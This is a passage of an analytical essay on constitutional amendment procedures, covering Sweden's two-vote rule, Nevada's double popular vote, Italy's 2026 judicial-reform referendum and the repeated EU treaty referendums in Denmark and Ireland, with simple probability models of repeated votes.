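In 2026 the Riksdag used the procedure to write a right to abortion into the constitution and to make it easier to restrict citizenship and freedom of association. The government had set up an inquiry with members from the parliamentary parties in June 2023, and it reported in January 2025. The government's bill, *En grundlagsskyddad aborträtt samt utökade möjligheter att begränsa föreningsfriheten* (2025), is dated 4 December 2025. The Riksdag approved the bill on 20 May 2026, and voters elected a new Riksdag on 13 September, which approved it again on 11 November. The amendments come into force on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026).

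The two votes were only 175 days apart, because the constitution sets no minimum interval between them. It does require nine months between the day the proposal first comes before the Riksdag's chamber and election day, a requirement the government met with about nine days to spare. In theory the Riksdag could hold the first vote the day before an election and the second little more than two weeks later, since a new Riksdag normally convenes on the fifteenth day after the election. A proposal that passes its first vote early in a term may have to wait almost four years for its second.

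The nine months therefore give the public and the parties time to discuss the text before people vote. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can waive them, but only if five sixths of its members agree. The committee's report of the same title (2026) lists seventeen members who took part in the decision on the bill, so a waiver would have needed fifteen of them. The Left, Centre and Green parties had one member each, and these three, who all objected to parts of the bill, could together have blocked a waiver. This safeguard is stronger than New York's, where the governor alone can waive the three-day wait.

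All the parties in the Riksdag already supported Sweden's abortion law, which allows abortion on request until the end of the eighteenth week. The government wanted the amendment to guarantee the right in case opinion changed. This is a limited form of precommitment, because the amendment obliges the Riksdag always to have a law that protects the right but lets members change its terms by ordinary legislation.

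The other changes loosened existing guarantees. The constitution had protected almost every citizen who had ever lived in Sweden from losing their citizenship. The amendment lets the Riksdag pass laws that revoke the Swedish citizenship of people with a second nationality if they obtained that citizenship through false information or other improper conduct, or have been convicted of crimes that seriously harm Sweden's vital interests. The Riksdag may also restrict associations that engage in serious crime for gain, whereas before it could restrict only groups involved in terrorism, military-style activity or the persecution of an ethnic group. The Riksdag had added terrorism to these grounds by the same two-vote procedure, with the 2022 election in between.

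The bill combined all these changes, and at the final vote in November the newly elected Riksdag had to accept or reject them together. A Green motion, Riise's *med anledning av prop 2025/26:78*, welcomed the abortion right but opposed the changes on citizenship and association. Dadgostar, in a Left Party motion on the same bill, opposed the citizenship changes and a provision that allows special limits on abortion for non-citizens. The Riksdag rejected both motions in May. A member who decided over the summer that the constitution should include the abortion right but not the citizenship clause could not vote for one without the other. Adopting the abortion right alone would have required another first vote and another election, normally in 2030.

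The rule on identical wording limits what members can do with their time for reflection, as a similar rule does in the House of Lords procedure. But it also means that the text is fixed before the election. If the new Riksdag could amend the text, it could pass provisions that voters had not seen.

### When voting has already begun

A dispute in Virginia was about the purpose of the election in between. The state's constitution requires the legislature, the General Assembly, to approve an amendment, approve it again after the next general election for its lower house, and then submit it to the voters. On 31 October 2025 the Democratic majority approved an amendment that would let it redraw the state's congressional districts in time for the November 2026 elections. Democrats had won six of the state's eleven seats under the existing map and were expected to win ten under the new one.

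More than 1.3 million people had already voted early in the 2025 election, according to The Highland County Press' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting amendment vote*. The legislature approved the amendment again in early 2026, and voters approved it by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393 in a referendum that ended on 21 April.

On 8 May the Supreme Court of Virginia annulled the result by four votes to three. Kelsey (2026) wrote for the majority in *Scott v. McDougle* that the procedure gives voters two chances to express a view, indirectly at the intervening election and directly in the referendum. Democrats had argued that an election is a single day in November (Axios, *Virginia Supreme Court throws out redistricting referendum results*, 2026), but the court held that it includes the early voting period. In the court's view, voters should know where candidates stand on an amendment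 before they vote (as summarised by Holtzman Vogel, *Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Redistricting Amendment*).

This result is awkward for a soft paternalist because voters had approved the amendment directly, which is better evidence of what they wanted than any election of legislators. Kelsey answered that the size of the Yes vote had no bearing on whether the legislature had followed the procedure. The state had also persuaded the court to postpone its review until after the referendum, so if the vote had settled the matter, nobody could have enforced the earlier steps.

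The court's decision is easier to defend as protecting others than as protecting the voters themselves. A party that can redraw districts to its own advantage has a strong motive to hurry. But the delay also ruled out using the new map in the congressional elections for which the majority wanted it, because the next election for Virginia's lower house is in November 2027, a year after them. Sweden's nine-month rule makes this kind of dispute unlikely, because the text has to reach the Riksdag long before anyone votes.

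### Other countries

Several European constitutions place an election between the proposal and the final decision, but they differ in how large a majority they require and in how much voters know about the text.

| Country | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bare majority for a full text | Bare majority for the same text |
| Denmark | Bare majority for a full text; an election follows if the government goes ahead | Bare majority for the same text, then a referendum, where Yes needs a majority of the votes and at least 40 percent of the electorate |
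| Norway | No vote; members submit a text in the first three years of a four-year term | Two thirds |
| Finland | Bare majority for a full text; five sixths can declare it urgent and skip the election | Two thirds of the votes cast |
| Netherlands | Bare majority in both houses for a full text | Two thirds of the votes cast in both houses |
| Belgium | Bare majority for a list of articles to revise; parliament then dissolves automatically | Two thirds of the votes cast in both houses |
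| Spain (basic rights, the Crown and other core provisions) | Two thirds of both houses for the principle; parliament then dissolves | Two thirds of both houses for the text, then a referendum |
| Greece | Three fifths of all members, in two ballots at least a month apart, for a list of articles | More than half of all members |

In Greece, the larger majority can also come after the election, if more than half but fewer than three fifths of the first parliament's members support a revision.

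Of these countries, only Sweden and Denmark let a bare majority in parliament amend the constitution by passing the change again after an election, and Denmark then requires the voters to approve it. In the others, supporters of an amendment who held 55 percent of the seats in every parliament for thirty years still could not pass it without help from the opposition. The requirement for a larger majority stops them, and the election only adds a delay.

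Because Belgium and Greece settle only a list of articles before the election, the new parliament can write a text that reflects what its members have learned, which Sweden's cannot do. But that text does not exist on election day, so voters can judge only whether to reopen an article, and they have to trust the winners to draft the replacement.

Automatic dissolution also discourages parliaments from starting the process, because it puts members' seats at risk. Belgian parliaments usually avoid this problem by adopting the list at the end of their term, when an election is due anyway.

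### What an election can confirm

A critic of the Swedish procedure can object that a general election confirms nothing about a constitutional amendment, because people vote on taxes, crime, schools and who should be prime minister. In 2026 seven packages of amendments were pending. They covered the independence of the courts, powers in war and crisis, Holocaust denial, the dismissal of ombudsmen, access for disabled people to certain media, public access to seized documents, and, in a single package, abortion, citizenship and association. *Vad står egentligen på spel i grundlagsbesluten efter valet 2026?* (2026), a paper by Sweden's small Pirate Party (Piratpartiet), points out that some of them moved power away from the political majority, while others gave the state new ways to restrict freedoms. No voter could express a view on all seven with a single vote for a party.

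*Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution* (Levinson, 2014) describes how the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman approaches the same problem in the United States. Ackerman agrees that American elections are "bundled", meaning that voters have to accept a mixed package of positions, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer a mandate from a single election. In his account, a movement earns the right to change the constitution by winning a series of elections, while its opponents get repeated chances to defeat it. Levinson is unconvinced, because many people vote for a candidate in spite of a particular position, and politicians who claim a mandate for it are often just serving themselves.

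Ackerman's reply works better for a movement that dominates politics for a decade than for a clause about dual citizens in one Swedish campaign. Defenders of the procedure can claim more modestly that the election gives opponents a chance to warn voters. Parties that oppose a pending amendment have reason to publicise it if it is unpopular, and a majority that ignores public anger will lose seats. A campaign with no quarrel over the amendment is some evidence that no large group strongly objects. The election also replaces the members, so a party that wins once by accident cannot change the constitution on its own before it loses power.

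This defence depends on disagreement between parties that could plausibly win. The Social Democrats, the largest party in the outgoing Riksdag, filed a separate statement on the abortion and citizenship bill but no formal reservation against it. The parties that did file reservations had won 66 of the 349 seats between them in 2022. A voter who disliked the citizenship clause could support one of these smaller parties but could hardly expect to stop the amendment. Those parties also had too few seats to force a referendum, which takes 117 members. The Swedish procedure therefore gives voters the least influence, and the election reveals the least about what they think, when the big parties agree.

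### Nevada's two popular votes

Eight days before the Swedish vote, Nevada's voters also finished adding a right to abortion to their constitution. They had voted on the question itself both times, so the problem of bundled issues did not arise. Nevada requires voters to approve a constitutional amendment proposed by citizen petition at two successive general elections. Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024) reports that no other state has this rule, which Nevadans adopted in 1962 with 56 percent of the vote. Florida's voters rejected a similar rule in 2020, and North Dakota's did so in 2020 and 2024.

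The second vote has changed some outcomes. Question 3, which would have introduced open primaries and ranked-choice voting, won 53 percent in 2022 and 47 percent in 2024. Support for a measure on energy regulation fell from 72.4 percent in 2016 to 33 percent in 2018. Ballotpedia counted 17 measures that had faced a second vote by the end of 2024. Voters approved 13 of them again, but the Yes share fell in 14, and the average change was a drop of 8.7 percentage points. Support rose most for medical marijuana, from 58.7 percent in 1998 to 65.4 percent in 2000.

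Two more measures passed for the second time in November 2026 (Nevada Public Radio, *Aaron Ford wins, Nevada ballot measures pass and midterm turnout surges*, 2026), bringing the total to 15 of 19. Question 6, which won 64.4 percent in 2024, writes the state's existing law permitting abortion through 24 weeks into the constitution. Question 7 requires voters to prove their identity. Its support fell from 73.2 percent in 2024 to 62.3 percent in the count reported the morning after the election in Natalie Note's *Nevada voters approve restrictive ID measure* (2026).

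A drop in support between the votes may mean that people have learned something, and they may learn it late because of how opponents campaign. The Nevada Independent's *Tracking 2026 Nevada ballot measures* (2026) cites a campaigner's observation that opponents sometimes save their efforts for the second vote. If so, voters hear mainly from one side before the first vote, and a real debate comes only before the second. The two-vote rule is partly responsible, since opponents with only one chance to win would have to campaign the first time. For Question 7, money explains little, at least until the summer. In the first half of 2026 its original sponsor raised just $3,000, and the main committee on each side reported no contributions.

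The voters also change between the two votes. General elections are held every two years, so one vote falls in a presidential election and the other in the midterms, when fewer people usually vote. A measure can lose votes between 2024 and 2026 because some supporters stayed at home, even if none of them changed their minds. Nevada's rule therefore tests whether a measure has broad enough support to win in two somewhat different electorates, as well as whether voters still support it after reflection.

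### Ackerman's two presidential elections

Ackerman has proposed a double popular vote that would avoid this difference between electorates. As Levinson describes it, a second-term president could propose an amendment to the United States Constitution, and Congress would have to approve it. Voters would then decide on it at each of the next two presidential elections, and it would become part of the Constitution if they approved it both times. The existing procedure requires the agreement of three quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block an amendment. Ackerman's proposal would remove that veto.

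Levinson shares Ackerman's dislike of the states' veto but objects that presidents and members of Congress would control what reached the voters. No president is likely to propose letting Congress remove presidents by a vote of no confidence, and Congress is unlikely to approve proportional representation for its own elections. It is also unclear whether Ackerman would require two thirds of Congress or only a majority. Levinson expects a delay of five or six years in most cases, which would make the procedure useless for any urgent problem.

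A four-year gap has advantages over Nevada's two years. Both votes take place when turnout is highest, and the president who proposed the amendment leaves office after the first, so people can judge the amendment at the second vote without also judging its sponsor. But if the gap were meant to make voters reflect, it would restrain the wrong people, because voters have to confirm their view after four years while the politicians who choose the question never have to reconsider it.

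### What a second vote filters out

A simple model illustrates the effect of a second vote. Suppose that a fixed share of voters, *s* percent, supports a measure, and that each result equals *s* plus random noise, caused for example by the weather or that week's news. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and is independent between the two votes. The probability of winning one vote is then Φ((*s* − 50)/2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

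A measure with 49 percent support passes a single vote only if the noise adds more than one point, which happens with probability 0.31. It passes both votes with probability 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10. A measure with 52 percent support passes a single vote with probability 0.84 and both votes with probability 0.71.

| True support | Passes one vote | Passes both of two votes | Passes both, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Wins at least two of three votes |
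|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 49 percent | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 51 percent | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 52 percent | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The second vote prevents most accidental victories, but it also defeats more measures that a majority really wants. At 52 percent support, the chance of a wrongful defeat rises from 0.16 to 0.29. A measure needs true support of about 51.1 percent to have an even chance of passing twice, so the repeated vote works like a slightly higher threshold. It is more accurate than a higher threshold, however, because it measures public opinion twice. A single vote with a 51.1 percent threshold would pass the 49 percent measure with probability 0.15 and the 52 percent measure with probability 0.68, both worse than with two votes.

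These results depend on the errors being independent. If the same false story misleads people both times, or the same confusing question is on the ballot, a measure that wins by mistake will probably win by mistake again. With a correlation of 0.5, the 49 percent measure passes both votes with probability 0.16 instead of 0.10. If the errors are identical, it passes both votes with probability 0.31, the same as its chance of passing one, so the second vote only adds delay. Madison's worry about misrepresentation applies here. A longer gap makes independence more plausible because more circumstances will have changed. The 175 days between the Swedish votes gave less assurance of independence than four years would.

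In Nevada, a measure reaches its second vote only if it won the first, and winners tend to have been lucky, so support should fall a little even if no opinions change. In the model, for a measure with exactly 50 percent support and noise of 2 points, the average winning result overstates support by 1.6 points. That is much too little to explain the average fall of 8.7 points. Either the noise in these votes is much larger than 2 points, or the opinions and the voters really changed between elections. Ordinary noise cannot explain the energy measure's fall of 39 points.

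The model fits parliaments less well, because party discipline makes most members' votes predictable. Two votes of the Riksdag differ mainly because parties have gained or lost seats, usually for reasons unrelated to the amendment. Sweden's double vote therefore filters out amendments that depend on one parliament's composition, but an error that all the large parties share will pass both times.

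### Doubts, deadlines and the advantage of No

There is good evidence for doubting a first vote in Nevada, where voters reversed 4 of their first 19 approvals and usually gave less support the second time. That is enough to justify a pause for the whole class of measures. In Sweden there is less reason to worry about haste. A cross-party inquiry had worked on the 2026 amendments for a year and a half, and the text was public for nine months before the election. The stronger reason to doubt a single Riksdag vote is that members may use a temporary majority for their own benefit.

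The best argument for calling the devices soft is that a persistent majority can amend the constitution in both Sweden and Nevada. Swedish supporters need half of the members plus one in two parliaments. Nevadans need more than half of the voters twice, and a failed campaign can start again if it collects enough signatures, roughly 149,000 in 2026. But the noise in the results means that a narrow majority may need more than one attempt, which takes money and volunteers. Persistence can also come too late, as it did in Virginia. Sweden's Committee on the Constitution can shorten the nine months before the election, but nobody can waive the election. The only way to speed up an urgent amendment is to call an early election.

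The procedures favor No, because a measure must win twice to pass and a single defeat stops it. Holding a third vote whenever the first two disagree would remove this advantage. As the last column of the table shows, a measure with 50 percent support would then have an even chance, the 52 percent measure would pass more often than under a single vote, and the 49 percent measure would pass less often. Nevada had no such third vote in 2024, when Question 3 lost its second vote after winning its first, so its supporters had to start over.

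The usual reason for favouring No is that a mistaken Yes is harder to correct. With constitutional amendments, this is partly because of the slow procedure itself, since removing a provision usually means going through it again. Once an amendment passes, the procedure therefore favours its supporters. Before November 2026, Nevada's double vote worked against supporters of a constitutional right to abortion, and now it hinders any petition to repeal that right. Swedish opponents of the citizenship clause are in a worse position. They would need two votes and an election to restore the old guarantee, whereas a bare majority can now use the new power to revoke citizenship with an ordinary law.

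## Referendums that confirm or reopen a decision

Nevada's voters always get a second vote on an amendment they have approved. In most countries, a people votes again on its own decision only if the government or parliament decides to ask. Politicians often call such a repeat referendum "confirmatory", but the word also covers votes in which the people accept or reject a measure that parliament has passed. Those votes let the people check their representatives, whereas a repeat referendum makes them check their own earlier decision, so it matters who decided that this check was needed.

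### How Article 138 works

Article 138 of the Italian constitution provides for a confirmatory referendum on constitutional amendments. The interior ministry described the procedure in a dossier for voters (Ministero dell'Interno (2026)):

1. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each pass the same text twice, with at least three months between a chamber's first and second votes. The second vote requires more than half of all members.
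2. If both chambers reach two thirds in the second vote, the amendment becomes law and nobody can request a referendum. If even one chamber falls short, the government publishes the text for information only.
3. For three months after publication, a fifth of the members of either chamber, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can request a referendum.
4. If somebody does, a majority of the valid votes decides, however few people turn out.

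If nobody requests a referendum, Italy's president must sign the amendment into law, so silence counts as consent. Scholars therefore disagree about the referendum's purpose, as Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026) explains. One view is that it confirms the will of parliament. The article favors the other view, that it is "oppositional", a way for minorities to stop a change that would otherwise take effect.

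Under Article 138, as under the Swedish rule on transferring powers to the European Union, a very large majority in parliament replaces a further check. This works badly when the large parties agree with one another and many voters disagree with them. In 2012, during a debt crisis, the Italian parliament wrote a balanced-budget rule into the constitution by more than two thirds in both chambers, so voters could not demand a referendum. An amendment to shrink parliament did go to a referendum in 2020, even though almost the whole Chamber had supported it in the final vote in 2019, because the Senate had passed it with less than two thirds.

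Article 138 is hardly paternalism toward the people, because it restrains a parliamentary majority and gives voters a decision they would not otherwise have. It does favor the existing text, since voters can overrule parliament when it amends the constitution but not when it refuses to. But whether a referendum can be held depends on the size of the majority in parliament, which nobody can change after seeing how the people voted.

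### The judicial reform of 2025 and 2026

Giorgia Meloni's government used this procedure for a reform of the judiciary. Italian judges and prosecutors belong to one profession, and a single council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), manages their appointments, promotions and discipline. The reform would have separated the two careers, given each its own council with most members chosen by lot, and moved discipline to a new court.

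Supporters had serious reasons for the reform. Carucci (2026), in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity*, points out that Italy adopted a more adversarial criminal procedure in 1989, under which a judge should stand apart from the prosecutor, and that a scandal in 2019 exposed secret dealings between politicians and factions of magistrates on the council. Opponents replied that parliament could separate the careers by ordinary law. They also argued that the lottery would weaken the magistrates, because the magistrates' members would be drawn from all judges or prosecutors, while the lay members would come from a list that parliament had chosen.

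The Chamber passed the bill on 16 January 2025, the Senate on 22 July and the Chamber again on 18 September, according to a committee record of the Senato della Repubblica (2025). The Senate gave its final approval on 30 October, 100 days after its first vote, by 112 votes to 59 with 9 abstentions (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice, career separation* (2025)). A two-thirds majority would have required more than 130 votes.

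Parliament did not change a word of the reform in any of the four votes. Groppi (2026), in *El rechazo de la reforma constitucional sobre la magistratura en Italia*, describes this as unprecedented in Italian constitutional history. She advised a No committee, but Carucci, who defends the reform, also criticises the government for shutting out the opposition. The three-month intervals gave members time to find faults in the text, but they could not correct them because the government refused to accept amendments.

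Four groups of deputies and senators, some of them from the governing parties, requested a referendum within days. Supporters of an amendment can want a referendum as much as its opponents do, because winning gives their reform and their government the people's endorsement. Fifteen citizens then began collecting signatures for their own request. Di Florio, one of the fifteen, writes in *Cronaca di un referendum* (2026) that they wanted a clearer question on the ballot and more time to explain a technical reform.

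The fifteen organisers got the question changed but did not get more time. Earlier governments had waited until the three months for requesting a referendum were over before setting a date. This one called the vote for 22 and 23 March while the organisers were still collecting signatures, and a court rejected their challenge. On 6 February the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, accepted the request of 546,343 voters and rewrote the question to list the seven articles that the reform would change. The government kept the date, which was then about six weeks away.

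Early polls had shown a clear lead for Yes, but No won by 14,461,375 votes to 12,448,216, or 53.7 to 46.3 percent, on a turnout of 58.9 percent. These are the interior ministry's totals for voting inside Italy, reproduced in Istituto Ixè's *Referendum Costituzionale 22-23 marzo 2026* (2026). Some reports give No about 53.3 percent because they include voters abroad, 56 percent of whom chose Yes (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026)). Including the electorate abroad also lowers the turnout to 55.7 percent.

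| Year | Subject of the amendment | Yes, millions | No, millions | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Powers of the regions | 10.4 | 5.8 | 64.2% | 34.1% |
| 2006 | Form of government and devolution | 9.6 | 15.5 | 38.4% | 53.8% |
| 2016 | The Senate and the regions | 12.7 | 19.0 | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| 2020 | Fewer members of parliament | 17.2 | 7.5 | 69.6% | 53.8% |
| 2026 | The judiciary | 12.4 | 14.5 | 46.3% | 58.9% |

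The table gives the ministry's figures for all five constitutional referendums, again for Italy only. The 2026 reform won two million more Yes votes than the one that passed in 2001, but it failed because far more opponents turned out.

### The text or the government

A confirmatory referendum works as a check on a text only if voters judge the text itself. In *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum*, Rainsford (2026) reported that the referendum "had turned into a vote on" Giorgia Meloni's government. Elly Schlein, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called the result a clear political message to Meloni, but the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, declined to read any political meaning into it.

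Istituto Ixè estimated how people voted from 2,200 interviews, weighted to match the results. Of those who had voted for Meloni's party in the 2024 European elections, 76 percent voted Yes and 5 percent No. Of Democratic Party voters, 78 percent voted No and 4 percent Yes. Ixè's figures suggest that most of No's lead of 2.0 million came from people who had stayed at home in 2024, about 5.8 million of whom voted No and 4.0 million Yes. Turnout was also weak among people who had voted for the governing coalition's smaller parties in 2024, about 30 percent of whom abstained. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) argues instead that voters did not follow party lines, since the parties campaigning for No had won only a minority of votes in earlier elections.

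People can vote with their party and still be judging the text. Few can work out for themselves how a lottery for judicial councils would work in practice, and a party they trust is a reasonable guide. In a YouTrend poll, 69 percent of voters said they had voted to judge the reform and 28 percent to send a political signal. Among No voters, 61 percent said they had voted to preserve the constitution. People may overstate how much they thought about the question, but these answers do not fit the idea that most voters were simply punishing Meloni. She also had not threatened to resign, as Matteo Renzi had before he lost the 2016 referendum.

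Voters who want to preserve the constitution are also judging how the amendment was passed. Groppi concludes that Italians distrust amendments that a governing majority pushes through alone, as in 2006 and 2016. Carucci concludes from the same evidence that treating the constitution as sacred may make it impossible to repair. Plutino (2026), in *Classe dirigente cercasi disperatamente*, expects no important amendment to pass by absolute majority for many years. If he is right, Article 138 will in practice require two-thirds of parliament, although an absolute majority there and a majority of voters are formally enough.

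Groppi also objects that voters had to give a single Yes or No to a reform whose parts had little to do with one another. Somebody who favoured separate careers but disliked the lottery had the same problem as the Swedish legislators who wanted the abortion clause without the one on citizenship. A No therefore shows that voters rejected the package, but reveals little about their views on each part. This is tolerable so long as parliament can divide the package and try again, and Article 138 doesn't prevent that.

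### Denmark and Ireland vote again

European treaties have produced the best-known repeat referendums. An EU treaty takes effect only after every member state ratifies it. Ireland must hold a referendum whenever a treaty requires a change to its constitution, and Denmark must hold one when a treaty transfers powers and fewer than five sixths of the members of parliament approve it. Three times, voters in Ireland or Denmark rejected a treaty and then approved it within a year and a half.

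| Treaty and country | First vote | Yes | Turnout | Second vote | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | 2 June 1992 | 49.3% | 83.1% | 18 May 1993 | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Nice, Ireland | 7 June 2001 | 46.1% | 34.8% | 19 October 2002 | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| Lisbon, Ireland | 12 June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.1% | 2 October 2009 | 67.1% | 59.0% |

The treaty texts stayed the same each time, but the governments changed the accompanying terms. After the Danish No, seven of the eight parties in parliament agreed on a list of demands. At the Edinburgh summit in December 1992, the other member states accepted four exemptions for Denmark. It would stay out of the single currency, common defence and supranational cooperation on justice and policing, and EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship.

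The Irish government obtained less after voters rejected the Nice treaty than after they rejected the Lisbon treaty. In June 2002 the member states declared that the Nice treaty did not affect Ireland's military neutrality, though they had never claimed otherwise. The government also added a sentence to the constitutional amendment on the ballot, barring Ireland from joining a common EU defence without another referendum. After the first Lisbon vote, it got legally binding guarantees on taxation, neutrality, and the Irish constitution's provisions on abortion, family and education. The most substantial concession was that every member state would keep a commissioner, because the treaty would have allowed the EU to reduce the size of the European Commission.

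### Why the answers changed

*The Puzzle of Double Referendums in the European Union* (2015) and the book *Framing the European Union* (2015), both by the political scientist Ece Özlem Atikcan, compare the campaigns using interviews with campaigners, media coverage and opinion data. In the first votes, the No side had the advantage. It could connect a long and obscure treaty to subjects people cared about, such as abortion, taxes or sending young men to a European army, while the Yes side defended institutional changes that interested few voters. Rejection also seemed harmless, since the old treaties would stay in force.

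The Yes side had learned from its defeat by the second campaign. It could now point to the written guarantees to answer the No side's most effective arguments, and No campaigners found it hard to raise the same fears again. The Yes side also had a vivid new argument, that a second No would isolate the country or damage its economy. On Atikcan's account, the treaty mattered less than which side could make the other option look dangerous, and in the second campaign that was the Yes side.

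Between Ireland's two votes on the Nice treaty, the No vote hardly changed, from 529,478 to 534,887, while the Yes vote doubled from 453,461 to 906,317. The simplest explanation is that the first No voters mostly kept their view and that people who had stayed at home the first time outvoted them. Between the two Lisbon votes, by contrast, the No vote fell by about 268,000 while the Yes vote rose by about 462,000, so many No voters must have switched sides or stayed at home.

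Both patterns fit a soft paternalist reading. In the first Nice referendum, fewer than one in five registered voters voted No, which is weak evidence of what the Irish people wanted. After the first Lisbon vote, the most common reason No voters gave in a Eurobarometer survey was that they did not know enough about the treaty. They had followed a No slogan that advised people who didn't know to vote No. If lack of information produced the answer, asking again after a year of explanation resembles telling Mill's walker that the bridge is unsafe. Denmark's first vote on the Maastricht treaty is stronger evidence of what the people wanted. Fewer than 50,000 votes separated the sides, but turnout was 83 percent and the country had debated the treaty intensely for months.

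### Repeating only the unwelcome answer

The soft reading does not explain why governments accepted Yes votes that raised the same doubts. A government that asks again only when it dislikes the result is not checking whether voters understood their choice. In 1987 the Irish approved the Single European Act, which prepared the European single market, with 70 percent in favour on a turnout of about 44 percent. Turnout was much lower than at the first vote on Lisbon, and the treaty was no easier to read, yet the government did not propose a second vote.

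The simple model used for Nevada, again with noise of 2 points, gives the probability *p* that the measure wins a single vote. If the government repeats the vote once after a No but never after a Yes, the measure passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| True support | One vote | Repeat only after a No | Repeat after either answer, with a third vote if the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
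| 49 percent | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 51 percent | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 52 percent | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A measure that 51 percent of voters oppose is more likely than not to pass if its sponsors can try twice. With three tries, a measure with 48 percent support would pass with probability 0.40. Repeating the vote whether the measure passes or fails makes the minority less likely to win, whether it supports or opposes the measure.

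Luck of this size does not explain the European results, which moved by 7 points in Denmark and by 17 and 21 points in Ireland. Voters clearly responded to something. But the model illustrates an asymmetry that persuasion does not remove. When only a No leads to another vote, a persistent majority for Yes needs to win only once, while a persistent majority for No has to win every time, without knowing how many votes there will be.

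Reversibility is a reason to hold a second vote after a Yes, as Nevada does, so it does not justify holding one after a No. A country that rejects a European treaty can accept it the next year, but a country that has ratified one can change it only with the agreement of every other member.

A better defence of the second vote is not paternalist. An Irish No stopped the treaty for hundreds of millions of people in countries that had ratified it or were about to, and those countries could fairly ask whether the Irish objection was firm and whether they could address it. Politicians who rely on this defence should say that the second vote is for the sake of others, and should not tell voters that it is for their own benefit.

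A repeat referendum is the strongest case of hard paternalism in disguise when officials decide to hold it after seeing the result and would not have held it after the opposite result. They may call the first vote hasty or ill-informed, and may even believe it, but they would have accepted an equally hasty or ill-informed vote for the other side. A rule that schedules a second vote in advance, whatever the first result, avoids this objection because nobody knows when adopting it which side's victory it will put at risk.

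In 1992, New Zealand held a vote on changing its electoral system, having promised a binding second vote if a majority wanted change. About 85 percent did, but in 1993 only 54 percent chose the new system over the old one. Because the government had made its promise before the first vote, nobody could accuse it of calling a second one because it disliked the result. The rule still favored the existing system, since a majority against change would have ended the matter at once.

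Another option is to let either side trigger a repeat vote. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can put a constitutional amendment on the ballot, whatever voters decided before. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by 67 percent in 1959 and approved it by 66 percent in 1971, and few people now think the second vote disrespected the first. The twelve-year gap also helped, because a new generation had come of age and the second vote did not look like an attempt to wear voters down.

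### When new terms make a new question

Governments that hold a second referendum usually argue that the question has changed. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it in 1993 with four exemptions for Denmark. On this view the second vote was not a repeat, just as a buyer who turns down a house at one price and accepts it at a lower one has not been made to choose twice. The buyer's first refusal got him a better price, and Danes who voted No in 1992 could also feel that their refusal had been useful.

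The reply that a second vote is on a new question is strong if the new terms bind somebody and meet the objections people raised. Denmark's exemptions clearly do. Danish voters chose to keep the currency exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015, and gave up the defence exemption only in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, so they evidently cared about the difference between the two packages. The guarantee that Ireland would keep a commissioner was also a real change. The declaration on neutrality before the second Nice vote is better described as information, because it mostly repeated what the treaty already meant. Correcting a false belief about a treaty is a legitimate reason to ask again on soft paternalist grounds, but the question is then the old one, and the government should have been equally ready to correct false beliefs that had helped the Yes side.

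Terms can also get worse. Atikcan found that the Yes campaigns improved the offer but also made the consequences of refusing it look worse. If the other member states would have gone ahead without Denmark, voters deserved to know, and the warning was information, like the label on Mill's poison bottle. If leaders created the danger to get the answer they wanted, they were applying pressure, which makes a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's scale. Such pressure is hard to tell apart from a genuine warning, since the people who issue the warning often have the power to make it come true. In Ireland in 2009, much of the pressure came from a financial crisis that no campaigner had caused, and many voters saw membership as protection from it.

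Governments seek new terms only after a result they dislike, so even a generous new offer does not make repeating referendums fully even-handed. No Irish government that won a referendum then tried to use the losing side's objections to negotiate a better treaty. New terms can therefore justify a particular second vote without showing that the practice treats both answers alike.

### The Venice Commission's guidance

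The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* in 2007 and revised it in 2022. Under the 2007 code, for a certain period after a binding referendum, parliament should not adopt a rejected text without a new referendum or use another route to revise a text that voters approved. The code does not ban asking voters again.

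By this standard the Danish and Irish governments behaved better than those of France and the Netherlands. In 2005 French voters rejected a proposed European constitution by 55 percent and Dutch voters by 62 percent. The Lisbon Treaty then kept much of its content, and both countries' parliaments ratified it without a referendum. The treaty was a different text, and the Dutch vote had been only advisory, so neither country clearly broke the rule, but French and Dutch voters, unlike the Danes and the Irish, had no second chance to vote No.

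The Commission also wants the basic rules, including those on a referendum's effects, to stay fixed for a year before the vote. This supports deciding in advance what will follow from each result. It also requires the parts of a question to be intrinsically connected, so that nobody has to accept or reject unrelated provisions together. That requirement supports Groppi's complaint about the Italian ballot.

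The Commission advises against requiring a minimum turnout, because such a rule makes staying at home count as a No vote. Suppose that half of 100 voters must take part. If 45 vote Yes and 4 vote No, the proposal fails, because only 49 have voted. If two more opponents vote No, it passes by 45 to 6. Opponents therefore do best by staying away. They can do this in Italy, where the constitution requires half of the electorate to vote in a referendum on repealing an ordinary law. In 2022 a referendum on repealing several laws on the justice system failed because only about a fifth of voters took part. Article 138 sets no minimum turnout, and in 2026 both sides tried to get their supporters to vote.

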